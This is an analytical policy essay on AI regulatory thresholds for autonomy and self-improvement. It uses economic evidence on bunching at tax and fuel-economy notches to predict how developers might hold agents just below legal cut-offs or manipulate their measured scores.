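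The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as a capable mid-career research engineer working for each OpenAI researcher. Models at this level require stricter security controls. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or produce a jump between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI is then supposed to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

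The first version of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category with its own levels. The 2025 version replaced that category with self-improvement and moved "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of research topics. OpenAI studies these topics but sets no thresholds or required safeguards for them.

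Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels for AI research. The first covers models that have already accelerated AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and the second covers models that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The recommended security rises from level 3 at the first to level 4 at the second, on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. Since the company would reach these levels one at a time, its duties grow in tiers.

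Companies can revise all of these thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so, but California's SB 53 gives them some legal force. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that includes its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, which may be tiered, and to follow that framework. A company that promised stronger security for a model that could automate its research, and then failed to provide it, could face a civil penalty. The company could change the promise, but it would then have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

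### Triggers and step heights

The table lists what starts each set of duties and how much a developer's obligations change there. The federal rows describe proposals.

| Instrument | Trigger | Just below | Added just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations (presumption), or a Commission decision under Annex XIII | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
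| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute | No provider duties | Provider duties of the model's tier |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None | Short model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| California SB 53, large developer | The same, plus more than 500 million dollars in revenue | Duties of a frontier developer | Binding safety framework, risk summaries, fines of up to 1 million dollars |
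| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with 72-hour incident reports and fines of up to 3 million dollars |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developer size | Lighter tier | Frameworks, audits, ongoing assessments |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI model | Free to release | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier model | No federal duties | Embedded evaluators, safety standards, liability, possible limits on growth and minimum oversight |
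| Anthropic policy (2026) | AI research doubles the pace of progress | Regular risk reports | Company's own measures |
| OpenAI framework (2025) | Model matches a mid-career research engineer, then full automation | No special controls for self-improvement | Stricter security, then a halt to development |
| Google DeepMind framework (2025) | AI research accelerates, then a model automates a whole team's work | No special security for AI research | Security level 3, then level 4 |

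None of these laws or bills attaches binding duties to a measured autonomy score. The EU AI Act lists autonomy among many factors for the Commission to consider, and the SAFE AI Act would let an agency require human oversight without first scoring an AI system's autonomy. SB 53 can turn a company's promise about automated research into a legal duty, but the company sets the threshold, judges when a model has reached it and may revise it later.

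## Why does a cliff-edge reward stopping just below it?

If a law attached duties to a measured time horizon, developers would have a reason to aim for particular scores. Suppose a legislature imposes the full set of duties, costing 12 million dollars a year, on every agent with a time horizon of 8 hours or more, and none on agents below that. Each extra hour is worth 2 million dollars a year to the developer, as before. These figures are illustrative, and the threshold is 8 hours instead of 40 only to keep the numbers small.

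Take a developer whose agent could reach h hours, where h is more than 8. The developer can hold the agent just under 8 hours and pay nothing, or it can go past the threshold, earn another 2(h − 8) million dollars a year and pay 12 million. Going past is worthwhile only if

2(h − 8) > 12, which means h > 14.

The table applies the same sum to eight developers, one for each hour from 8 to 16, in millions of dollars a year.

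| Horizon the agent could reach (illustrative) | Extra value above 8 hours | Cost of duties | Net result of going past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 1 | 12 | −11 |
| 9.5 hours | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| 10.5 hours | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| 11.5 hours | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| 12.5 hours | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| 13.5 hours | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| 14.5 hours | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| 15.5 hours | 15 | 12 | +3 |

Six of the eight developers keep their agents' time horizons just under the 8-hour threshold. Together they withhold 18 hours of time horizon, worth 36 million dollars a year. They also run no safety tests and file no incident reports, because the law imposes no obligations on agents below the threshold.

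The general result is short. If J is the jump in the burden at the threshold and v is the value of one more unit of the measure, then

held-back range = J / v.

The range of agents held back equals the jump in cost, J, divided by the value of each extra hour of autonomy, v, which here is 12 / 2 = 6 hours. A 12 million dollar jump at 40 hours would therefore hold back agents that could reach 40 to 46 hours, and the range would be just as wide at any other threshold. With n agents per hour of autonomy, the value withheld is n × J² / (2v), which grows with the square of the jump. Doubling the cost of the duties to 24 million dollars would double the range to 12 hours and quadruple the value withheld, to 144 million dollars if n is 1.

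The value of an extra hour of autonomy also varies between products. A popular agent might earn its developer 12 million dollars for each extra hour, so the held-back range would be one hour. For a niche product earning half a million dollars per extra hour, the range would be 24 hours. A cliff-edge with a fixed cost therefore restrains niche products far more than popular ones, although wide use probably increases the harm an agent can do.

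### The excess and the gap

Without the law, there would be one agent for each hour of time horizon. With it, there are seven between 7 and 8 hours, none between 8 and 14, and one per hour after that. Economists call the excess just below the 8-hour threshold bunching. A developer that could reach exactly 14 hours is the marginal buncher, because it does equally well by stopping just below the threshold or going on to 14 hours.

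Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out the general condition for Pakistan's income tax, in which crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. The dominated range is the set of incomes just above the threshold at which a taxpayer would have more money, and more free time, by earning less. Its width is the jump in the tax bill at the threshold, divided by what the taxpayer keeps of each further rupee above it:

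D = (ΔT + Δt × z\*) / (1 − t − Δt)

In this formula, z\* is the threshold, t is the tax rate below it, Δt is the increase in the rate above it, and ΔT is any lump sum due above it. For the agent, the lump sum is 12 million dollars, the rate does not change, and the developer keeps 2 million dollars for each further hour, which gives the same 6 hours.

The formula also covers the zigzag notch, where both the level and the slope of the cost change. Suppose that once an agent reaches 8 hours, duties cost 1.5 million dollars for each hour of its time horizon, counted from zero. The jump at 8 hours is again 12 million dollars, but the developer now keeps only half a million dollars of the value of each further hour. The dominated range becomes 12 / 0.5 = 24 hours, so a developer whose agent could reach 30 hours would stop at 8. Two laws with the same jump can therefore differ fourfold in how many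 agents they hold back.

The incentive to stop is strongest right at the threshold. Going from 8 to 9 hours brings a gain of 2 million dollars but duties that cost 12 million, equivalent to a tax rate of 600 percent. The rate falls to 100 percent for going from 8 to 14 hours and to 50 percent for going from 8 to 20. Ordinary taxes never reach such rates, so a cliff-edge can change the behavior of people whom ordinary taxes barely affect.

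### Kinks and people who barely respond to prices

If the charge of 1.5 million dollars per hour instead applied only to hours above 8, the threshold would be a kink. A developer would still keep half a million dollars of each further hour, so in this simple example nobody would stop at 8.

Some developers would stop early, because improving an agent takes work, and a smaller reward makes the last bit of work less worthwhile. Economists measure this response with an elasticity. A person with an elasticity of 0.1 earns about 1 percent less when the share they keep of an extra dollar falls by 10 percent. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, showed that bunching at a kink, where the tax rate rises, is proportional to the elasticity, so there is none when the elasticity is zero. Bunching also depends on the proportional change in the share people keep, so a tax rate that rises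 from 0 to 10 percent should have the same effect as one that rises from 90 to 91 percent.

Bunching occurs at a cliff-edge even when the elasticity is zero. In Kleven and Waseem's dominated range, people would be working more for less money, so the range should be empty whatever their tastes for work and leisure. A higher elasticity adds to the bunching. For example, a developer that could reach 15 hours would have slightly more money after paying for the duties than if it stopped below the threshold, but perhaps not enough to justify the extra work.

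With an elasticity of 0.1, near the bottom of their estimates for self-employed Pakistanis, their model implies that the 12 million dollar jump in the example holds back agents that could reach up to about 15.4 hours. A kink that took half the value of every hour above 8 would hold back only those that could reach up to about 8.6. At an elasticity of zero, the jump would still hold back agents that could reach up to 14 hours, and the kink would hold back none.

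Some taxpayers, however, treat a kink as if it were a cliff-edge. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) found in South African tax records that the number of taxpayers dropped just above the income where tax first becomes due, as it would above a cliff-edge. One explanation is that people wrongly think the higher rate applies to all their income. Another is that paying any tax involves some trouble, which amounts to a small hidden jump. The second explanation could apply to an AI law whose fees started at zero, because owing even a dollar might require registration, record-keeping and legal advice.

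### Why some stay above the threshold

Real distributions rarely have an empty gap. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90 percent of wage earners in the dominated ranges did not respond, even though they could have had more money for less work. They attribute this to frictions such as the cost of changing jobs and not knowing the tax rules.

The easiest friction to add to the example is a fixed cost of adjusting. Suppose the six agents that could reach between 8 and 14 hours are already on the market when the law takes effect, and that cutting one back costs its developer the equivalent of 6 million dollars a year in engineering and lost contracts. Staying above the threshold costs each developer between 1 and 11 million dollars a year (last column of the table). Only the developers of the three agents closest to 8 hours would lose more than 6 million by staying, so they cut back, and the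 other three pay for the duties. The value withheld falls from 36 million dollars to 9 million.

Kleven and Waseem use this leftover group to estimate the share of people whom frictions keep from moving. They divide the number of people observed in the dominated range by the number expected there without the threshold, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution. In the example, the share is 3 / 6, or one half. Dividing the observed bunching, 3 agents, by the half that did respond gives 6, the number that would bunch without frictions. Kleven and Waseem consider this estimate a lower bound, because the gain from moving shrinks with distance from the threshold and frictions therefore stop more people further out. A regulator with a few dozen agents to count would get a much rougher estimate than they did from a whole country's tax records.

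Anagol and colleagues explain the leftover group differently. In their model, people choose among a few separate income opportunities, not from a continuous range. Developers are often in this position because they release particular models. A developer whose only workable designs have horizons of 2 and 9 hours would earn 4 million dollars with the weaker agent and 18 − 12 = 6 million with the stronger one, so it would stay in the dominated range. If the weaker design reached 5 hours, it would earn 10 million and the developer would choose it. This kind of bunching is spread out below the threshold, so a regulator looking only for scores of 7.9 would miss it.

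Expected future gains also narrow the dominated range. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, considers people whose earnings today raise their wages later. If each hour above 8 also gave a developer experience worth 1 million dollars for its next model, an hour would be worth 3 million dollars and the range would shrink from 6 hours to 4. The range could not disappear, because just above the threshold the developer gains very little extra experience but the duties still cost 12 million dollars.

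Frictions probably matter less for AI developers than for wage earners in Pakistan, because there are few leading developers and they employ lawyers. Anagol and colleagues found that small businesses with paid tax practitioners targeted thresholds more precisely than those without. Waseem also reports that the number of people in dominated ranges slowly declined, so a lack of bunching in the first year of an AI law would be weak evidence about later years.

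A cliff-edge may also persuade some developers to leave the market. An agent with a 20-hour horizon might earn 40 million dollars a year and cost 30 million to run. If the duties turn that 10 million profit into a 2 million loss, and stopping below 8 hours would bring in only 16 million, the developer withdraws. Kleven and Waseem point out that this almost never happens close to the threshold, because stopping just below it is nearly as good for the developer as having no law. The losses from withdrawal therefore occur further above the threshold, where a study of scores near 8 hours would miss them.

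### Real, avoidance and timing responses

So far, every developer that stopped below 8 hours has offered a less able agent. This is a real response because it changes the thing being regulated. A developer could instead lower the measured score while customers kept using the same agent, or release the agent a week before the law took effect. Both would be avoidance responses.

Slemrod proposed that people respond to taxes most strongly by changing the timing of transactions, next by avoidance and accounting, and least by changing how much they work or save. Part of his explanation is that governments often tax a stand-in for what they care about. Capital gains tax, for example, falls due when an owner sells an asset, and the date of sale has little to do with when the owner spends the money. Owners can therefore easily move the sale. Time horizon would be a similar stand-in, since legislators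 care about what unsupervised agents do to people and the score only measures performance on a set of test tasks.

The held-back range formula also applies to avoidance, with v replaced by the cost of lowering the score by one hour. Suppose a developer can do that for half a million dollars a year without changing the product (again an illustrative figure). It will do so rather than give up an hour of autonomy worth 2 million. The range becomes 12 / 0.5 = 24 hours, and developers will report scores just under 8 for agents that can work through 30-hour tasks. No agent becomes less autonomous, and none of these developers carries out the duties. If lowering the score cost 3 million dollars an hour, developers would choose the real reduction at 2 million, and the range would return to 6 hours. Making a measure expensive to manipulate therefore reduces bunching and makes any remaining bunching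 more likely to reflect real reductions in autonomy.

A regulator cannot tell from the scores alone whether developers really limited their agents' autonomy or only lowered the measured scores, because both produce an excess of scores just below the threshold. Kleven and Waseem separated real changes in income from misreporting by comparing the taxable income that wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, which are much harder to falsify. The comparison suggested that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. A regulator could similarly compare an agent's test score with logs of the tasks customers give it, provided the developer did not control both.

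### When stopping short is what legislators wanted

Bunching can be the purpose of a law when developers really do limit their agents, though it is often described as gaming. If agents with long time horizons are dangerous, a legislature may be pleased that six developers held theirs under 8 hours. The 18 hours they withheld were worth 36 million dollars, or 2 million an hour. If each of those hours would have caused more than 2 million dollars of expected harm a year to other people, society gains from the bunching.

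According to Slemrod, Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen argued in 1985 for deliberately using notches to encourage activities such as charitable giving. A subsidy on every donation pays mostly for gifts that people would have made anyway, whereas a grant that starts above a certain amount spends less on them.

A similar argument for the AI threshold treats the 12 million dollars as the cost of making a long-horizon agent reasonably safe. On that view, a developer should go past 8 hours only if the extra autonomy is worth at least that much, and the cliff-edge leads developers to make that comparison. The argument depends on whether the necessary safeguards increase sharply at 8 hours. If an agent at 8.5 hours needs only slightly more testing than one at 7.9, its developer must spend 12 million dollars because of a small increase in risk, and stopping below the threshold to avoid that cost wastes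 value.

Slemrod's discussion of the US Gas Guzzler Tax describes a wasteful response of this kind. Carmakers whose models fell just short of a better tax band made them slightly more economical, as the tax was meant to encourage. But near the boundaries between bands, the average reward for each extra mile per gallon was 4,720 dollars, while the estimated benefit to society was 800 dollars. Carmakers therefore had reason to spend far more on these small improvements than the improvements were worth, and little reason to improve cars in the middle of a band.

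## How strongly have taxpayers and firms responded to such thresholds?

The responses are large enough to see in raw counts of taxpayers, firms and cars, although many people who face a cliff-edge in their income tax do not respond. Economists have documented bunching at thresholds in incomes in Pakistan, company size in Finland and France, and the fuel economy and weight of cars in North America and Japan. The car studies are the closest parallel to a law on AI autonomy, because the tax on a car can depend on its score in a laboratory test that the manufacturer's engineers know well.

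### How economists estimate bunching

Nobody can observe how many people would have reported an income of 299,000 rupees if the tax had not jumped at 300,000. Bunching studies infer that number from the rest of the distribution. Kleven and Waseem, whose study of Pakistan's income tax supplied the formula for the dominated range, sorted taxpayers into bands 100 rupees wide. Around each threshold they marked off an excluded range where they expected the tax to have moved people. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts:

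n_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β₉z_j⁹ + (a separate term for each excluded band) + error

Here n_j is the number of taxpayers in band j and z_j is the income in that band. The separate terms for the excluded bands keep those bands from influencing the curve. The curve across the excluded range is the counterfactual, an estimate of the counts without the threshold. The bunching, B, is the observed number of taxpayers just below the threshold minus the counterfactual number.

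To turn B into a distance, they compare it with how crowded the distribution is:

average response = B / (f₀ × (1 − a))

In this formula, f₀ is the predicted number of people per rupee at the threshold, and a is the share of people who don't move because of frictions. With the earlier illustrative figures (3 extra agents, one agent per hour and half of the developers not responding), the formula again gives 6 hours.

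The researcher has to judge which range to exclude and how flexible to make the curve, and a poor choice can create apparent bunching or hide real bunching. The curve also has to account for clustering that has other causes. Almost 60 percent of self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan reported incomes in even thousands, and the tax thresholds were also round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore measured the clusters at similar round numbers with no tax threshold, such as 250,000 rupees, and subtracted a cluster of that size from the bunching. A 40-hour threshold for AI agents would raise the same problem, since 40 hours is a working week and a natural target for a product.

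The method's most important assumption is that the threshold has not affected anyone outside the excluded range. Evidence from Finland suggests this can be badly wrong for firms.

### Income tax in Pakistan

Kleven and Waseem studied the tax records of everyone who filed a personal return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008, about a million returns a year. The self-employed paid a single rate on their whole income, which rose from 0 to 25 percent in steps at thirteen thresholds. At 300,000 rupees the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees to a taxpayer's bill.

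Among self-employed people who didn't report round numbers, Kleven and Waseem found that bunching at most of the thresholds they examined was 1.6 to 4.4 times the average height of the fitted curve in the excluded range just below the threshold. Larger jumps produced more bunching. However, 50 to 80 percent of those in the dominated ranges had not moved. After correcting for these people, Kleven and Waseem estimated that the thresholds would lower reported incomes by 5 to 15 percent among the people who respond, and by 2 to 5 percent for wage earners.

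These responses to small changes in tax rates were large because a cliff-edge creates a strong incentive, not because Pakistanis are unusually sensitive to tax. The implied elasticities were modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and around 0.05 or lower for wage earners.

In 2008 the government let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one without jumps, which in effect replaced every cliff-edge with kinks. Bunching then vanished at the old thresholds Kleven and Waseem examined, except for a small remainder at 500,000 rupees. Bunching at the new kinks was never statistically significant, although marginal tax rates there were between 20 and 60 percent. This is the most direct evidence that the jump, rather than the tax itself, causes bunching. But the new system was complicated, and about a fifth of the taxpayers who would have paid less under the new schedule still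 calculated their tax under the old one. Confusion may therefore explain some of the missing response to kinks.

A small amount of bunching remained at 500,000 rupees after the reform. Wage earners below that income still did not have to file a return if their employer had already reported their wages, so the remaining bunching measures how much people will do just to avoid paperwork. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also duties to write, report and publish, though a safety framework takes far more work than a tax return.

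Pakistan's income tax also had a threshold based on the share of income from self-employment. Taxpayers who earned half or more of their income that way paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, and everyone else paid the lower rates for wage earners. Many taxpayers reported a self-employment share just under 50 percent. Others reported exactly 50 percent and so faced the higher rates. Kleven and Waseem suggest that these people either split their income evenly out of habit or were trying to get the lower rates but misread the rule.

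About two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real, according to the earlier comparison with employers' reports. Nobody else reports the income of the self-employed, and audits were rare, so their larger response could include a good deal of evasion.

### Firms that stop growing

Bunching studies examine people close to a threshold, but *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) examines firms much further away. From 1973 to 2009, Finland charged a higher payroll tax to firms whose capital depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their machines and buildings) had exceeded a threshold the previous year. The final threshold was 50,500 euros, and crossing it raised the employer's rate by about 2.5 percentage points for the most capital-intensive firms. Firms with little capital relative to their wage bill faced no increase. The researchers had records of every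 Finnish firm from 1996 to 2016, so they could compare the years before and after the government abolished the threshold.

Their argument is that small delays accumulate. A firm that decides not to cross this year starts next year smaller than it would have been. In the simplest version of their model, a firm is either small or large. Each year a small firm becomes large with probability q, and a large one becomes small with probability h, so in the long run the share of large firms is q / (q + h). If the threshold deters a fraction p of the firms that would have crossed, the share falls to

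(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + h)

With illustrative values of 10 percent for q and 30 percent for h, a quarter of all firms are large. If the threshold deters 18 percent of crossings, that share falls to 21.5 percent. The missing firms need not be near the threshold, since some would have grown much larger.

Jysmä and colleagues estimated the share of firms that the threshold deterred from crossing by comparing the growth of firms just below it with that of smaller firms. The threshold deterred about 18 percent of the firms that would otherwise have crossed, or 20 or 26 percent when the comparison used even smaller firms. From the estimated share and data for 2005 to 2007 alone, they predicted how company sizes would be distributed without the threshold, and the prediction closely matched the actual distribution in 2011 to 2013. While the threshold was in force, there were about 18 percent fewer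 firms above it than there would have been without it. The shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount of depreciation. A standard bunching study would have treated those firms as unaffected and used them to estimate the distribution without the threshold.

They also estimated that the threshold lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10 percent among the firms it affected. This result is less secure. The usual method compares firms above and below the threshold before and after the reform, and it found almost nothing. For labour costs, the difference was 0.4 percent. Jysmä and colleagues argue that the usual method goes wrong because the reform changes who is in each group. Once the tax ended, firms that had been holding back crossed the line, and since they were smaller than the firms already there, they pulled down the average. The correction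 is

true effect = usual estimate + w × (average above − average below)

where w is the share of affected firms that the threshold had been holding back, and the averages come from before the reform. With the correction, the effect on labour costs becomes about 15 percent, so almost all of it comes from the second term. That term assumes that the firms holding back resembled the typical firm below the threshold. If they were already larger than typical, which seems plausible for firms ready to cross, the correction is too big. The 18 percent shortfall doesn't depend on this assumption.

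Most of the Finnish response appears to have been real. Firms could have kept their tax depreciation low on paper, but depreciation in their financial accounts, which auditors check at almost all of these firms, showed the same pattern. Jysmä and colleagues also found that company splits could not explain the results, and that firms did not rely much on renting equipment or outsourcing to stay below the threshold.

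French labour law is the best-known case of this kind, because many of its rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. According to Jysmä and colleagues, several studies, including one by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, found the same pattern, in which missed growth reshapes the whole distribution of firm sizes. Those studies fitted detailed models of how firms choose their size, which can predict the effect of rules that no government has tried. But each setting needs its own model, so the French estimates are hard to apply elsewhere. Other researchers found the same pattern around the reporting requirements of France's wealth tax.

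UK firms below the threshold for value-added tax (VAT) may register voluntarily. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, studies this choice together with bunching, in which firms keep their turnover just below the threshold. A firm that sells mainly to other businesses can gain from registering, because it can reclaim the VAT on its purchases and its customers can reclaim the VAT it charges. Such a firm has no reason to stay below the threshold, but a hairdresser with the same turnover does, because most of its customers cannot reclaim VAT. Some AI developers might likewise accept safety duties early because their corporate customers want audited agents. A regulator that saw little bunching could then wrongly conclude that the threshold placed little burden on any developer.

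Evidence on how firms respond to other size-based rules is mixed. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, cite suggestive evidence that some American companies shrank to avoid the securities rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and evidence that livestock farms kept their herds below the size at which stricter federal rules apply. The Clean Air Act exempts small firms in polluted counties, but a study found no sign that firms adjusted their size in response. It found that they moved to counties where the rules didn't apply.

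### Cars and the fuel economy test

The US Gas Guzzler Tax is the closest match to a law that scores AI agents. For *Car Notches* (2010), Sallee and Slemrod obtained a list of every car taxed under it since it began in 1980. Since 1991, the tax has been zero for cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, 1,000 dollars for cars just below that, and 7,700 dollars for the least efficient cars. It changes once for each full mile per gallon, between ratings ending in .5 and .4, so it is 4,500 dollars on a car rated 14.5 and 5,400 dollars on one rated 14.4.

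The government sets a car's rating by averaging its results from two laboratory tests, one for city driving and one for highway driving. In each test, a driver takes the car through a fixed course on a dynamometer, a treadmill for cars, and fuel use is calculated from the exhaust. Manufacturers settle engine size and body shape years ahead, when they know the eventual rating only roughly. A few months before production, they test prototypes and learn how close they are to a step. They can then still fit lighter parts, different tyres, low-friction lubricants or a panel that smooths the air under the car.

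Manufacturers can also reprogram the gearbox. Some cars with manual transmissions force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe manufacturers install this feature to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits that they say disable it. An owner who uses such a kit drives a less economical car than the one the government rated. Repeating the test until a good result comes up doesn't work well, because manufacturers must report all valid tests and average the results.

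Between 1991 and 2009, 150 taxed models had ratings ending in .5, on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 had ratings ending in .4. If nobody aimed for the steps, the two endings would be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Models that sold well were more likely to be on the lower-tax side, as one would expect if adjusting a model costs a fixed amount and the tax saving applies to every car sold. The main exceptions were ultra-luxury cars, whose buyers may not notice a few hundred dollars.

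The response was strongest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax begins. Sallee and Slemrod expected, from the general shape of the distribution, that 57 percent of the models within one mile per gallon of that threshold would be above it, but 82 percent were. If the tax did not change the total number of models near the threshold, more than half of those that would have been below it moved above. The tax saving at that step is larger than at most others, and manufacturers may also want to keep the official "gas guzzler" label off their cars. If a law classed some AI agents as "high autonomy", developers could similarly try to avoid the label even if the duties were light.

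Evidence from untaxed vehicles supports the view that the tax caused this pattern. Ratings did not cluster at .5 among cars too economical to be taxed, or among exempt light trucks with the same fuel economy as taxed cars. The exemption also affected which vehicles sold. Around 1985, when the tax reached cars rated as high as 20 miles per gallon, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 fell steeply and that of trucks with the same ratings jumped. In other work, Sallee concluded that manufacturers had designed vehicles to qualify as light trucks. Slemrod gives similar examples of products designed to fit a tax definition. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers there produced a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. After Chile taxed cars heavily but not panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats came on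 the market.

Sallee and Slemrod also assessed whether the extra fuel economy was worth having. They assumed that each extra mile per gallon is worth 800 dollars to society, the average value of the steps. But a manufacturer's reward for improving a car depends on how close the car already is to the next step.

| Last digit of the car's rating | Smallest gain that crosses a step (miles per gallon) | Tax saved per mile per gallon gained (dollars) |
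|---|---|---|
| .5 to .9 | 1.0 to 0.6 | 800 to 1,333 |
| .0 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| .1 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| .2 | 0.3 | 2,667 |
| .3 | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| .4 | 0.1 | 8,000 |

A manufacturer with a car at .4 will therefore spend up to ten times what the improvement is worth to everyone else. Averaged over the cars that manufacturers seem to have adjusted, the reward was 4,766 dollars per mile per gallon. Some adjustments cost almost nothing and others cost nearly as much as the reward, so Sallee and Slemrod put the average cost at half the reward. For each mile per gallon gained, the net benefit to society is

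800 − 4,766 / 2 = −1,583 dollars.

The loss averaged 10.50 dollars per taxed car, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of 2.70 dollars per car from the same kind of late adjustment. Both figures depend on the assumed benefit of 800 dollars, but the adjustments cause a net loss unless each mile per gallon is worth more than 2,383 dollars to society.

The illustrative law imposes duties costing 12 million dollars once an agent's time horizon reaches 8 hours. A developer that lowered its agent's score from 8.4 to 7.9 hours would save that amount, or 24 million dollars per hour of time horizon.

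### Labels and surprise announcements

Manufacturers also respond when no tax is at stake. American law requires every new car to carry a label showing its city and highway fuel economy in whole numbers. The government rounds the test results, so 29.49 miles per gallon becomes 29 and 29.50 becomes 30. Of 1,424 highway ratings within a tenth or so of a rounding point, 791 were on the favourable side, as were 742 of 1,382 city ratings. These splits are less uneven than under the tax but far too uneven to be chance. The three big American manufacturers bunched more than the rest. Sallee and Slemrod suggest this is partly because those companies have long practice in fine-tuning ratings to meet a separate federal standard for average fuel economy. If a regulator published whole-number autonomy levels with no duties attached, developers who thought customers cared about the level might still aim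 for a particular side of each boundary.

Canada offers evidence on how quickly firms respond. In March 2007 its government unexpectedly announced stepped taxes on inefficient cars and stepped rebates for efficient ones. Manufacturers had already designed and rated their 2007 models, but had several months to adjust most of the 2008 ones. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Of the 46 whose tax or rebate changed, 41 moved to a better step and 5 to a worse one. General improvement in fuel economy could explain part of that, so they also examined models that had been near a step in 2007 and whose rating then changed. Twenty-six of these landed on the step or just past it, and three landed just short.

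### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel economy standards allow heavier cars to burn more fuel. This is meant to spread the burden, since a common target would be much harder for large cars to meet than for small ones. The targets fall in steps as weight rises. Under the standard in force until the late 2000s, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre for a car weighing just under 1,520 kilograms to 10.5 for one weighing 1,520 kilograms. Manufacturers have to meet the targets on average across all the cars they sell, so adding a few kilograms to a car just under a threshold makes compliance easier for the whole fleet.

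Ito and Sallee sorted every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into 10-kilogram weight bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, much as Kleven and Waseem did for incomes. At 1,520 kilograms they found 285 more models than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. At 2,020 kilograms the ratio was 8.5. The clusters appeared in the band where each step began, so manufacturers could evidently control weight to within 10 kilograms.

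When the government introduced a new standard with different weight steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps. If manufacturers had preferred a weight of 1,520 kilograms for engineering reasons, those reasons would not have disappeared in the same year. Ito and Sallee estimated that the rules led manufacturers to make about 10 percent of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, or about a tenth of the car's weight.

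Ito and Sallee could not see which cars had gained weight, because there were no visible gaps below the steps. To estimate the gain of 110 kilograms, they assumed that each extra car came from somewhere in the band immediately below. The new standard had narrower bands, which mechanically reduced the estimated gain for most cars, so they regard their figures as a lower bound.

The cars really did get heavier, but this worked against the purpose of the law. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Using an American estimate of how weight affects fatal accidents, Ito and Sallee calculated, as a rough figure, that the added weight in each year's 5 million new cars would cause about 100 additional deaths over the cars' lifetimes, at a cost of about 1 billion dollars. The usual contrast between real responses and avoidance leaves out this important case, in which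 a manufacturer really changes the product, but not the feature the law was meant to improve.

In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target for all cars if manufacturers could not trade credits with each other, because it evened out the cost of complying. Its incentive to make cars heavier cancelled part of that gain. A single target with trading evened out the cost equally well without creating that incentive.

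### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers would probably ignore a threshold less often than Pakistani taxpayers did. Kleven and Waseem found that people were less likely to stay in a dominated range, where earning less would have left them with more after tax, if they had filed tax returns before or showed other signs of sophistication. This suggests that ignorance was a main reason people stayed there. A developer whose team runs evaluations every week would, like a carmaker, know its score and have time to act before release.

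AI developers would find it harder than carmakers to target a threshold precisely. Carmakers moved fuel economy by a tenth or two of a mile per gallon because the test gives stable results and small physical changes have predictable effects. Time-horizon estimates have much wider error margins, so a developer would have to aim further below a threshold to be confident of staying there. Bunching would then be more spread out and harder to see, even if the developer gave up more autonomy.

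The size of these responses should not carry over to AI agents. Incomes fell by 5 to 15 percent and car weights rose by about 10 percent because of what those thresholds cost and how easily people could adjust. For an AI agent, the held-back range depends on what the duties cost and how easily developers can change its score. The finding that popular cars bunch more may reverse for AI agents. Carmakers pay the Gas Guzzler Tax on every car, so they save the most by adjusting popular models. The duties in most AI laws cost about the same however many people use the model, so they restrain popular agents least, as in the earlier example.

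Jysmä and colleagues' result probably applies more to revenue thresholds than to autonomy scores. A developer approaching SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold resembles a Finnish firm approaching 50,500 euros of depreciation, since both figures come from audited accounts and depend on years of growth. The Finnish threshold also stood for decades, which gave small delays time to add up. At the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, leading agents would pass a fixed number of hours so quickly that a developer could hold back only briefly before falling far behind its competitors. Smaller developers might hold back for longer, because their agents improve more slowly and the duties are a larger expense for them.

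The Japanese result carries over most directly because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of a score or on the number of firms. It arises whenever a law relaxes a duty in exchange for a feature that is easy to add. If developers faced lighter duties for agents that request human approval, they could add approval prompts that users click through without reading. The agents would really have changed, as the Japanese cars did, but their users would be no safer.

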